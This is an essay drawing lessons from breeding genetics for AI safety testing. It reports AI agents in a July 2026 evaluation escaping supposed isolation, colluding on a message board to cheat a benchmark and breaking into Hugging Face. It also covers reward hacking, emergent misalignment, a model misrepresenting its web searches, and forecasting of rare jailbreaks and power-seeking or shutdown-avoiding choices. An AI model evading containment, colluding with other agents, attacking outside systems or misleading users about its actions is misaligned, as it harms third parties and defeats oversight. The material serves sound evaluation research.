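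Emergent misalignment supports the central point of the MIRI reply, because training changed traits that nobody had selected. But in the experiments with insecure code and bad advice, the models came to resemble a familiar sort of villain rather than changing in arbitrary directions, and a developer who knows this can test for it. This fits the objection about simple solutions better than the idea of unlimited strange possibilities. It is still not very reassuring, because "behave like a malicious person" may be simpler to learn from insecure code than "write insecure code but otherwise be kind".

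Gradient descent gives developers fine control over behaviour on the training examples, but side effects are changes in behaviour elsewhere. Its precision is therefore a weaker argument against side effects than it seems. Jose and Stastny's documents changed the model's stated opinion of cheating as planned, but the later training still went wrong.

The damage is easy to reverse, which gives some support to Christiano's optimism. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well. If good conduct in one area tends to bring good conduct in others, correlated responses can help developers too, and breeding for docility might also produce other good traits. The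 artefact that *An Emergent Mirage* found in response lengths is a reason not to rely on the exact speed of recovery.

His imagined breeding programme, however, has careful people choosing the parents. In reward hacking, an automatic grader makes the selection, and it can keep rewarding cheats until someone checks. Boudry and Friederich's argument has the same limit, because domestication depends on owners who can tell a docile animal from a dangerous one. Christiano's boldest claim, that careful selection would keep working far beyond human abilities, remains untested, because in all these experiments people or other AI models could still recognise a bad answer.

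## Testing whether the regularity survives a change of conditions

A breeder can predict the next generation correctly, find no harmful side effects, and still be wrong about animals kept in different conditions from those in the records. Feed, housing and the other animals in the pen can all change which animal is best. AI evaluation results also depend on conditions, and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026 showed how much a test can miss.

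### One population, one environment

Heritability can rise merely because a farmer feeds a flock more evenly, since it comes from an analysis of variance, which divides up the differences among particular individuals in particular surroundings. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued from facts like this that an analysis of variance is not an analysis of causes. If two people lay bricks side by side, we can count how much of the wall each one built, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly divide the wall between them, because it depends on both together.

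Suppose two breeds of sheep reach these weights:

| | Poor pasture | Rich pasture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 40 kg | 60 kg | 50 kg |
| Breed B | 50 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg |

With equal numbers of each breed on each pasture, the breeds have the same average weight, so an analysis of variance attributes none of the variation to breed, half to pasture, and half to the combination of breed and pasture. Yet breed makes a 10 kg difference on either pasture, in opposite directions. If every farmer moved to rich pasture, breed would account for all the variation, and breed A would be the better choice.

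By Lewontin's argument, a breeder can use the heritability measured on one farm to predict next year's lambs there, but not to predict what would happen on another farm. For that, someone has to measure the animals in the new conditions or understand how the animals respond to those conditions.

Geneticists speak of a genotype-by-environment interaction when the difference between genetic types depends on the environment. Sometimes only the size of the difference changes. In more serious cases the ranking of the types changes too, so a breeder who selects in one environment may choose the wrong parents for another.

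For example, breeders had selected a Spanish line of meat rabbits for fast growth on unlimited food, but many farms restrict food to prevent digestive disease. In *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, Piles, David and colleagues (2017) split litters between full and restricted feeding and analysed the growth of 6,264 animals. The correlation between the rabbits' breeding values for growth on full feeding and on 75% of that amount was only 0.26. At that correlation, if a breeder picks two rabbits at random, the one with better genes for growth on full feeding also has better genes for growth on restricted feeding about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

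The formula for correlated responses also applies here, with growth under each system treated as a separate trait. If breeders can judge the animals equally well in both systems, selecting for growth on full feeding improves growth on restricted feeding about a quarter as much as direct selection would. The estimated correlation has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the true value could be near zero or above 0.6. Competition seems to be part of the reason the correlation is low. Rabbits with genes for fast growth tended to slow the growth of their cage-mates on restricted feeding, but the team found almost no such link on full feeding.

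### The breeder's equation in the wild

Wild animals test the breeder's equation severely, because weather, food and competitors change from year to year and nobody controls which animals breed. Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, write that the equation is usually reasonably accurate in breeding and experiments but much less so in the wild. They list four reasons why a trait may not change as predicted:

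- Selection also acts on another trait, which shares genes with the first and which nobody has measured.
- The trait's heritability varies with the environment. It might be lowest in harsh years, for example, when selection is strongest.
- The strength of selection itself varies with the environment, so an estimate from one set of years is wrong for another.
- The genes do change as predicted, but a change in living conditions pushes the trait the other way and hides it.

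In the Soay sheep of St Kilda, off the northwest coast of Scotland, a fall in body weight appears to have hidden a genetic change towards greater weight. Adult weight fell by around 100–200 g a year between 1985 and 2005, even though heavier adults survive the winter better and weight is heritable, which should have made the sheep heavier. An early analysis found that their estimated breeding values for weight had meanwhile risen by 5–10 g a year. Average weight probably fell because winters became milder and grass grew better, so small sheep that would once have died survived.

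The genetic part of this account was hard to establish. When other researchers allowed properly for the uncertainty in the breeding values, the estimated increase was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Hunter and colleagues added ten more years of data, estimated breeding values from about 36,000 genetic markers instead of family records, and simulated how far the values might have drifted by chance. They found an increase that drift was unlikely to explain, and concluded that the sheep had probably evolved towards greater weight even though they had become lighter.

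A trait can also appear to be under selection when it has no effect on survival. In superb fairy-wrens near Canberra, heavier nestlings are more likely to survive the four weeks after they leave the nest. Weight is heritable, yet average nestling weight has not changed. In *The 'algebra of evolution'*, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) studied 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons to find out why. If weight itself improved survival, genes for greater weight should also have improved survival, but the team found no sign of this. The standardised link between weight and survival was 0.108 for the birds' actual weights and −0.025 for the genetic part, indistinguishable from zero. Weight and survival rose and fell together within seasons and from year to year, so good conditions probably improved both.

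Breeders largely avoid this problem because they choose the parents themselves. If a breeder keeps the heaviest rams, weight is the reason those rams have offspring. Someone who observes that AI models with high safety-test scores have caused few incidents is in the same position as the fairy-wren researchers. The models may have caused few incidents because cautious companies built them and monitored them closely. If so, training another company's model to score well on the test might do little to prevent incidents.

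### Red deer that calved earlier

The breeder's equation did roughly match the evidence in one wild population, the red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the deer's average calving date moved 12.3 days earlier between 1972 and 2016. The heritability of calving date was 0.17, and females that calved earlier had more offspring over their lives. Given the strength of that selection, the equation predicted that the average date would move 1.45 days earlier over the 45 years.

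The observed change was 12.3 days, eight times the prediction, but the equation predicts only the genetic response to selection. The team estimated that response separately, from the breeding values of related deer, at 2.1 days. Warmer autumns and other non-genetic causes probably accounted for most of the rest, though about five days remained unexplained.

The match is weaker than it sounds, because the uncertainty in the genetic change ran from 4.5 days earlier to 0.7 days later, and many different predictions would have agreed with it. The prediction also depended on how the deer died. The team predicted an advance of about two days using only females that died naturally, but almost no change using only culled females. A new culling policy could therefore alter the forecast without any change in the deer's genes.

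### Hens that killed their cage-mates

Laying hens sometimes peck each other to death. Breeders can count a hen's eggs most easily if she lives alone, but her record then doesn't show how she treats other hens. Individual records from shared cages can be even more misleading, because a hen may do well there by harming her neighbours.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out a model that includes these effects. Each hen has a direct breeding value for her own performance and a social breeding value for her effect on each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, the total is:

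total breeding value = direct value + (n − 1) × social value

A hen's genes might add 10 eggs a year to her own output but reduce each cage-mate's output by 2. In a cage of nine, her total breeding value would be 10 − (8 × 2) = −6. She would look like an excellent parent on individual records, but if a breeder filled the cages with hens like her, each would gain 10 eggs from her own genes and lose 16 because of her cage-mates' genes.

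William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole families instead. He put the daughters of each father together in a nine-bird cage, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family according to how well the group survived and laid. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be attacked. The number of eggs per hen, counting hens that later died, rose from 91 to 237.

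Changes in the hens' surroundings between generations might have contributed to that fall, so a comparison at a single time is better evidence. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes such a comparison between three lines from the same commercial stock. The company had kept selecting the first line for about 20 more years, using records of hens in single cages.

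| Line | Rank for egg production in single cages | Mortality at 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial line, selected on individual records | First | 89% |
| Line selected by family group | Second | 20% |
| Unselected control | Third | 54% |

The company's records were correct, since its hens did lay best in the single cages where it had tested them. In shared cages, they laid worse than the group-selected hens, and far more of them died than in the unselected line. Breeding for performance in single cages had made the hens more dangerous to each other, and better records from those cages would not have revealed it.

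The 89% is higher than a farmer would normally have seen, because Muir and colleagues kept the lights bright and left the beaks untrimmed so that the behaviour would show fully. Commercial farms trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights to control pecking, which saved hens but also concealed how aggressive the line had become.

A later breeding experiment at a commercial company had more modest results. The breeders chose hens by how long their relatives survived in family groups. The selected hens outlived the controls by 13 days in the first generation and 19 days in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner than the controls in the fifth. Ellen and colleagues point out that deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate, so even a line selected for life in groups needs testing wherever it will live.

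### The quail experiment

Japanese quail, which also fight, allowed a more exact test of the theory. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) bred two populations for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method, the same feed and 16 birds to a cage. Cage-mates were half-siblings or closer in one population and came from different families in the other. The researchers recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died early.

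The kin groups and the mixed groups differed only in which birds shared a cage. The kin groups gained 1.30 g in each round of selection and the mixed groups 0.13 g. Mortality was 6.6% in the kin groups and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

The extended model accounts for this. With unrelated cage-mates, the response to selection on individual weight is proportional to:

direct variance + (n − 1) × covariance of direct and social values

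The team estimated a direct variance of 24.6 and a covariance of −1.2, so the sum is 24.6 − (15 × 1.2) = 6.6. The harm that fast-growing birds do to others cancels most of the benefit of their own growth. With a slightly more negative covariance, selecting for weight would have made each generation lighter.

If the cage-mates are relatives, an aggressive bird probably lives with other aggressive birds. Their attacks reduce its weight, so its own record now reflects the harm that its genes do. For groups with a relatedness of r, the sum becomes:

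r × variance of total breeding values + (1 − r) × 6.6

The variance of total breeding values in these quail was 222.6, nine times the direct variance, because each bird affects 15 others. Half-siblings have a relatedness (r) of 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 222.6 + 0.75 × 6.6 = 60.6, compared with 6.6 for unrelated birds. After an adjustment for the greater spread of weights in kin groups, the predicted response is about eight times as large as with unrelated birds. The experiment found a tenfold difference, but this ratio is imprecise because the response in the mixed groups was close to zero. The observed responses did not differ significantly from those predicted by the team's own, fuller calculation.

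### What repaired the model

The ordinary breeder's equation failed in hens because it left out how the animals affect each other. Breeders fixed this with a model that has one more term but still doesn't explain why hens peck. Researchers later found differences in fearfulness and brain chemistry in hens selected for survival, but the breeders hadn't needed to know about them. So a prediction's failure in new conditions doesn't prove that only mechanistic understanding will help.

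But the breeders could estimate the new term only after someone had put hens together, because even years of records from single cages contain no information about it. They also could not have assumed its direction. Among mink, those that bite most are also bitten most, while in some crossbred hens the longest-lived birds tend to shorten their neighbours' lives. Ellen and colleagues calculate that one round of individual selection for survival among unrelated hens would shorten survival by about eight days in those crossbreds but lengthen it by nearly ten days in purebreds.

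In another quail experiment, researchers estimated direct and social values separately and selected birds on the total. This worked much better than ignoring social effects, but the gain was smaller than theory predicted, probably because of errors in the estimated variances. Housing relatives together improved accuracy more than adding social values to the calculation did, and it didn't require estimating them.

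### How genomic predictions go out of date

Selection itself can also change the conditions. The marker scores that breeders use in genomic selection become less accurate over generations unless breeders keep updating them with new measurements.

One cause is that when an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, which sometimes separates a marker from the gene it tracks. If this happens with probability c in each generation, then without other influences a share of (1 − c)^t of their original association remains after t generations:

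| Chance of separation per generation | Association left after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

Breeders can slow this loss by using more markers, so that each important gene has one close by. But markers also help predict a trait by showing which families an animal comes from, and that information fades faster. An animal inherits half its DNA from each parent, a quarter on average from each grandparent, and about 3% from each ancestor five generations back.

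Selection is a third cause. If selection raises the frequency of a useful gene variant from 50% to 90%, the variance it contributes falls by almost two-thirds. The marker for the variant may still be perfectly accurate, but it does little to distinguish good parents from poor ones because most animals now carry the variant. Differences that the score never captured therefore matter more.

In the Soay sheep, genomic scores for adult weight had an accuracy of about 0.64, but researchers had calculated them from sheep in the same population. Someone who applied the same marker effects to that flock's descendants in 30 years could not assume the same accuracy. Similarly, a probe that developers trained on one version of a model can become less accurate on later versions.

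### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In many AI evaluations, one model works alone on one task for a limited time, and the tester records whether it succeeded and whether it did anything harmful. In real use, the model may work for days alongside other AI agents, with tools its testers didn't provide.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for each other. They began to cooperate on cheating the test, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Signs of trouble had appeared as early as May, and the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

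*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of a METR-led investigation, gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

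At least three features of the situation would have been absent from a short test of one agent on a task it could solve.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can solve its task has less reason to look for another way to pass.

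The agents also had a long time to work. The one that founded the main message board explored its surroundings for about seven hours and concluded that its task was impossible before it wrote to the others for help. A two-hour test would have recorded a persistent agent that had not yet contacted anyone. OpenAI found more generally that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

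The third feature was the presence of other agents. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand. One agent coordinated the work, sending out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

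In the hens, the harm fell on cage-mates, so it showed up as a poor average for the cage. These agents mostly helped each other, and the harm fell on outsiders. A developer who scored the group only on tasks completed might have considered the cooperation an improvement. A test of several agents together therefore also has to record what the agents do to people and systems outside the group.

### What the investigation can establish

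The investigation shows that agents behaved this way under these conditions, but not how much each condition contributed, because nobody has rerun the events changing one condition at a time. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They spent six days at the company with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model made mistakes and sometimes described other agents' conduct too charitably. Instances of it had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out deception.

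OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task, first with the simple set-up used for research and then with the software and instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the product set-up. OpenAI presents this as reassuring for customers, and it may be. But like heritability, the rate depends on the setting in which it is measured, so a rate measured in the products could be a hundred times too low for the same model inside the company's own research.

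The conditions of the test are only part of the explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that some of them extended this habit to unapproved channels. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to agents that were using an internal system as an improvised message board, and decided that the test could continue. Behavioural evidence of the problem existed before the attack, but it did not reach the people who could have interpreted it.

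### How to test for transfer

A developer might try to cover new conditions by changing one feature of a test at a time, but this can miss interactions that appear only when features are tested together. Suppose a model does something harmful in 0.1% of short tasks when it works alone. Longer tasks raise the rate to 0.5%, and the presence of other agents raises it to 0.3%. If the two effects added, the rate with both would be 0.7%. It could instead be 20%, because long tasks give the model a reason to seek help and the other agents provide it.

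Setting aside some of the test tasks at random doesn't solve the problem. If a developer has 500 solvable one-hour tasks and holds back 100 to check its predictions, those 100 are also solvable one-hour tasks. Good predictions on them show that the first 400 were a fair sample, and nothing about impossible tasks or week-long ones. The developer has to hold out whole conditions:

1. List how the intended use differs from the existing tests. The list should cover at least the length of the tasks, whether every task has a solution, the tools available, the presence of other agents, the instructions and monitoring, and any further training.
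2. Choose some of these conditions, and some combinations of them, and keep them out of all earlier testing and tuning.
3. Write down the predicted rate of each harmful behaviour in the held-out conditions, with a range, and say which results would count as a failure.
4. Run the same model in the old and new conditions, and compare the results with the prediction. Record effects on outsiders and on the group as well as each agent's own score.
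5. If the prediction fails, either limit the safety claim to the conditions where it held, or add the missing factor to the model and predict the results in another condition that nobody has yet tested.

Developers have an advantage over breeders in the fourth step. Piles and colleagues divided litters between two feeding systems because they couldn't raise the same rabbit under both. A developer can run identical copies of a model in both conditions, so any consistent difference comes from the conditions.

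Covering combinations of conditions is harder, because six conditions that are each present or absent make 64 combinations, and most real conditions have more than two levels. A developer can reasonably start with the combinations that users will meet most often and those where a failure would do the most damage. It should also run some tests without the usual safeguards. Beak trimming hid how aggressive the commercial hens were, and the instructions in an AI product may likewise hide a tendency that appears when someone changes those instructions.

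Testing in new conditions can be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation whose conditions included isolating the agents, and OpenAI wrongly believed they were isolated. Before a developer relies on a result that assumes isolation, it needs separate evidence that the agents were isolated. It also needs containment that would hold if the model behaved much worse than predicted.

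## Putting a bound on failures that rarely show

Even tests in the right conditions can miss a failure that happens only once in many thousands of uses. A developer can calculate how common a failure could be without appearing in a given number of tests. But the calculation depends on assumptions that both breeders and AI developers have found easy to violate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, a tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

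(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 clean tests are not enough to show it. The developer would need three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

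The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer reaches 10,000 tests by running 100 prompts 100 times each, it has tried only 100 prompts, and as many as 3% of the prompts users write could still cause failures every time. An overall bound can also hide a weakness in one group. If 1% of users write in Swahili and the tests include the same share, only 100 of the 10,000 are in Swahili, so the bound for those users is 3%.

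### Why healthy animals can carry a lethal fault

Animals have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive fault harms only animals with two faulty copies. An animal with one faulty copy, a carrier, is usually healthy but passes the fault to half its offspring.

Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a large herd are faulty, that only animals with two faulty copies are harmed, and that the animals mate at random. The chance of inheriting two faulty copies is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of inheriting exactly one is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so there are nearly 200 healthy carriers for every harmed animal. A breeder who examines 10,000 animals has a 37% chance of seeing no harmed ones. Even if every harmed animal dies before it can breed, the share of faulty copies takes about 100 generations to fall from 1% to 0.5%, because healthy carriers have 99% of them.

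A well-chosen test needs far fewer animals. If a bull is a carrier, half his daughters should be carriers too, so if he is mated with his daughters, one calf in eight should be affected. If the first 23 such calves are healthy, the breeder can be 95% confident that he is not a carrier. A carrier mated with random cows from the herd would produce only about one affected calf in 200, so the breeder would need about 600 healthy calves for the same confidence. The breeder has to know Mendel's rules to design the better test, but not which gene is faulty or what it does.

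### Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, over 500,000 granddaughters and more than two million recorded great-granddaughters. About 14% of the DNA in modern Holsteins comes from him. His descendants gave a lot of milk, so breeders had chosen well on the trait they were measuring.

Chief also carried a fault in the gene APAF1. Embryos need this gene for programmed cell death, which removes unwanted cells during normal development. A calf with two faulty copies dies before birth, usually 60 to 200 days into the pregnancy.

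Nothing in his daughters' excellent milk records showed this. As long as his mates did not carry the same fault, none of his calves could inherit two faulty copies. The losses came in later generations, after artificial insemination had spread his DNA so widely that both parents of a calf were often his descendants. Even then, the losses were hard to notice. If 4.5% of cattle are carriers, the fault ends about one pregnancy in 2,000, and farmers lose many more than that for other reasons.

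Geneticists estimate that the fault caused 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. They value the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion, roughly 70 times as much. Both estimates are rough. For the losses, they assumed 4.5% carriers throughout, but the share in American Holsteins exceeded 8% in the 1980s and 1990s. Since the losses depend on the square of that share, they may have been about three times as high in those decades. For the gain, they compared Chief with an average bull, although breeders without him would probably have used another very good one. They also didn't subtract the cost of the extra feed.

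Chief was probably still worth using, but the breeders who chose him did not know that some pregnancies would be lost as a result. Each lost pregnancy also cost only about $800. A developer can't assume that a rare failure in an AI model will do as little damage.

Researchers discovered the fault in 2011 by looking for animals that should have existed but didn't. They examined DNA markers in 58,453 Holsteins. Given the matings that had taken place, about 23 of these animals should have had two copies of a particular stretch of Chief's fifth chromosome. None did, which would happen by chance about once in ten billion times. Finding no cases was strong evidence here because the researchers knew how many to expect.

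They then read the DNA of Chief and three of his sons and found the mutation. A test for it identified 5,299 carriers among 246,773 Holsteins, but no animal with two copies of the mutation. Carriers' health and milk records look normal, but the test can identify carriers before they have offspring. By 2015, breeders had reduced the share of carriers in American Holsteins to about 2%, partly by avoiding carriers and partly by selecting for fertility.

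### The pig stress gene and BLAD

Popular bulls also spread bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency (BLAD). Calves with two faulty copies of the gene lack a protein that white blood cells need to leave the bloodstream and reach an infection. They usually die young from common infections, which also kill calves without the defect, so it went unidentified for decades. When around 15% of bulls in active service and 8% of cows were carriers, about three calves in 1,000 would have inherited two faulty copies.

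A DNA test for carriers of bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency became available in 1991. Powell, Norman and Cowan report in *Relationship of Bovine Leukocyte Adhesion Deficiency with Genetic Merit for Performance Traits* that 23% of the tested bulls that had entered artificial insemination programmes in 1989 were carriers. Three bulls had fathered 74% of those carriers. Breeding organisations stopped admitting carriers, and by 1993 none of the tested new bulls were carriers.

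The carriers still in service had better genetic scores for milk than other bulls, but this doesn't show that the fault increased yield, because breeders had kept only the carriers that were outstanding in other ways. When Powell and colleagues compared each bull's daughters with what his parents' records predicted, carriers had no significant advantage in any trait. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* cites studies that did find higher milk and protein yields in carriers, so the evidence conflicts. Heavy use of a few famous bulls could explain the fault's spread whether or not it increased yield.

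In pigs, breeders' choices favoured a harmful mutation more directly. *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in OMIA, a database of inherited animal traits, reports that in pigs with two copies of the mutation, a minor stress such as loading or transport can cause a rapid rise in temperature, rigid muscles and death. The condition also makes the meat pale and soft. It became a serious problem in many countries in the 1970s, partly because breeders were selecting strongly for leanness, which tends to accompany the mutation. Pietrain boars, which breeders used to reduce fat, brought the mutation into commercial herds, according to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*.

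The anaesthetic halothane triggers the same reaction, so breeders could use it to find susceptible pigs without waiting for a stressful journey. But carriers usually react normally, as do some pigs with two faulty copies. In 1991, *Identification of a mutation in porcine ryanodine receptor associated with malignant hyperthermia* reported the mutation, a one-letter change in a gene for a muscle calcium channel, in five lean, heavily muscled breeds. DNA tests could then identify carriers, and according to OMIA, breeders removed the mutation from most pig populations in about ten years.

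A DNA test detects only the defect it was designed to detect, and the same is true of many probes for AI models. American packing plants once found a mutation that causes stress syndrome in half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying. By 2006, about 5% of pigs that were dead or unable to walk carried it, but pigs were still collapsing, and *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* traces a second stress syndrome to a different gene. In Poland, mandatory testing of bulls reduced the inherited disease BLAD, but *Distribution of Recessive Genetic Defect Carriers in Holstein Friesian Cattle* found that 6.7% of 691 bulls carried another recessive defect, HH5.

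### The American corn blight of 1970

A long clean record can also mislead when all the cases share a weakness. Companies produce hybrid maize seed by crossing two lines, and they must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. During the 1960s, companies widely adopted mother plants that produced no working pollen because they had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Maize plants inherit their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from their mothers, so the hybrid seed had the Texas type too.

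By 1970, more than 85% of American corn hybrids had Texas cytoplasm, and they had yielded well for years. Then a new strain emerged of a fungus that had seldom caused serious damage. It destroyed about 15% of the crop (about 16% by other estimates), at a cost of $1 billion, according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*.

Good harvests on thousands of farms were closer to a single trial of the cytoplasm repeated many times than to thousands of independent tests, because almost every field had the same cytoplasm and almost none had met the new strain. If 10,000 fields had escaped serious disease, putting n = 10,000 into the formula would have given a bound of 0.03%, which would have been useless for predicting the next season.

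There had been warnings. Researchers had identified the strain in the Philippines in 1961, and it reached the Corn Belt in 1969. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a field experiment before the epidemic, with a different fungus, in which researchers planted pairs of maize lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. Only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker warned in the spring of 1970 that most of the crop had the same cytoplasm and was exposed to the new disease. By then it was too late to produce different seed for that year.

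*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that breeders and seed companies were very unlucky rather than grossly negligent. That seems fair about whether they could have predicted the strain's arrival. But just by counting how many hybrids had the same cytoplasm, they could have known that a single weakness would affect most of the crop.

Biologists later worked out the mechanism. The new strain, unlike the older one, makes a poison called T-toxin (Haridas, González and colleagues, 2023, *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*). Plants with Texas cytoplasm make an unusual protein, URF13, in the inner membrane of their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* links this protein both to the male sterility that had saved companies so much labour and to sensitivity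 to the toxin. When certain molecules bind to URF13, it opens holes in the membrane and the cell dies.

Farmers did not have to wait for this explanation. Once researchers identified the cytoplasm as the common factor, seed companies stopped using it, and the epidemic lasted only one year.

Copies of an AI model are even more uniform than the 1970 maize crop, because they all have the same weights. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards for one user will probably work for anyone else using the same version with the same safeguards.

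### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A model asked the same dangerous question 10,000 times may refuse 9,999 times and answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The forecast has four steps:

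1. The developer draws some test queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. It measures the elicitation probability of each query, p. It can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
3. It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores.
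4. It extends the line to the number of queries it expects in use.

The line has the form:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here, one query in n has a score of at least ψ, and a and b come from the fit. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect a straight line for many smooth distributions. On that line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same fraction.

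Suppose that the worst query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again at each further step:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query works | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
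| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, someone with 100,000 queries could find one that produces a failure when tried a few dozen times.

Many weak queries can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

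Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. For the worst query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the most dangerous ones.

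That is useful, but some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer should therefore treat a single forecast as a warning rather than a precise failure rate.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of that answer. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes much more compute, but it may be unavoidable for models that reason before answering, because the probability of an answer depends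 on the reasoning that comes first.

The researchers also looked for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They asked the model multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). On questions where no test prompt had made the model choose the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 0.14 on average, a small improvement on the simpler method's 0.18. A model's choice between two written options also may not match what it does when it can act freely.

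The experiments extended to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, but popular models receive billions of queries. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and the method does not account for this.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make tests resemble real use by building them from past conversations with an older model. The developer removes identifying details, deletes the final reply from each conversation and has the new model write its own. Another AI model then checks the new replies for unwanted behaviour.

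OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025, using ChatGPT conversations. The approach also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information, a problem that ordinary tests had not been designed to find.

Replay lets a developer estimate the failure rate before release, but the 3/n bound still applies. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failures, the rate could still be 0.003%, or 30 failures a day at a million uses per day.

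Mistakes by the checking model also become a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and that the checker wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A million replays would produce about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged replies to find the real failures. If the checker also misses half of the real failures, finding none in n replays bounds the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n.

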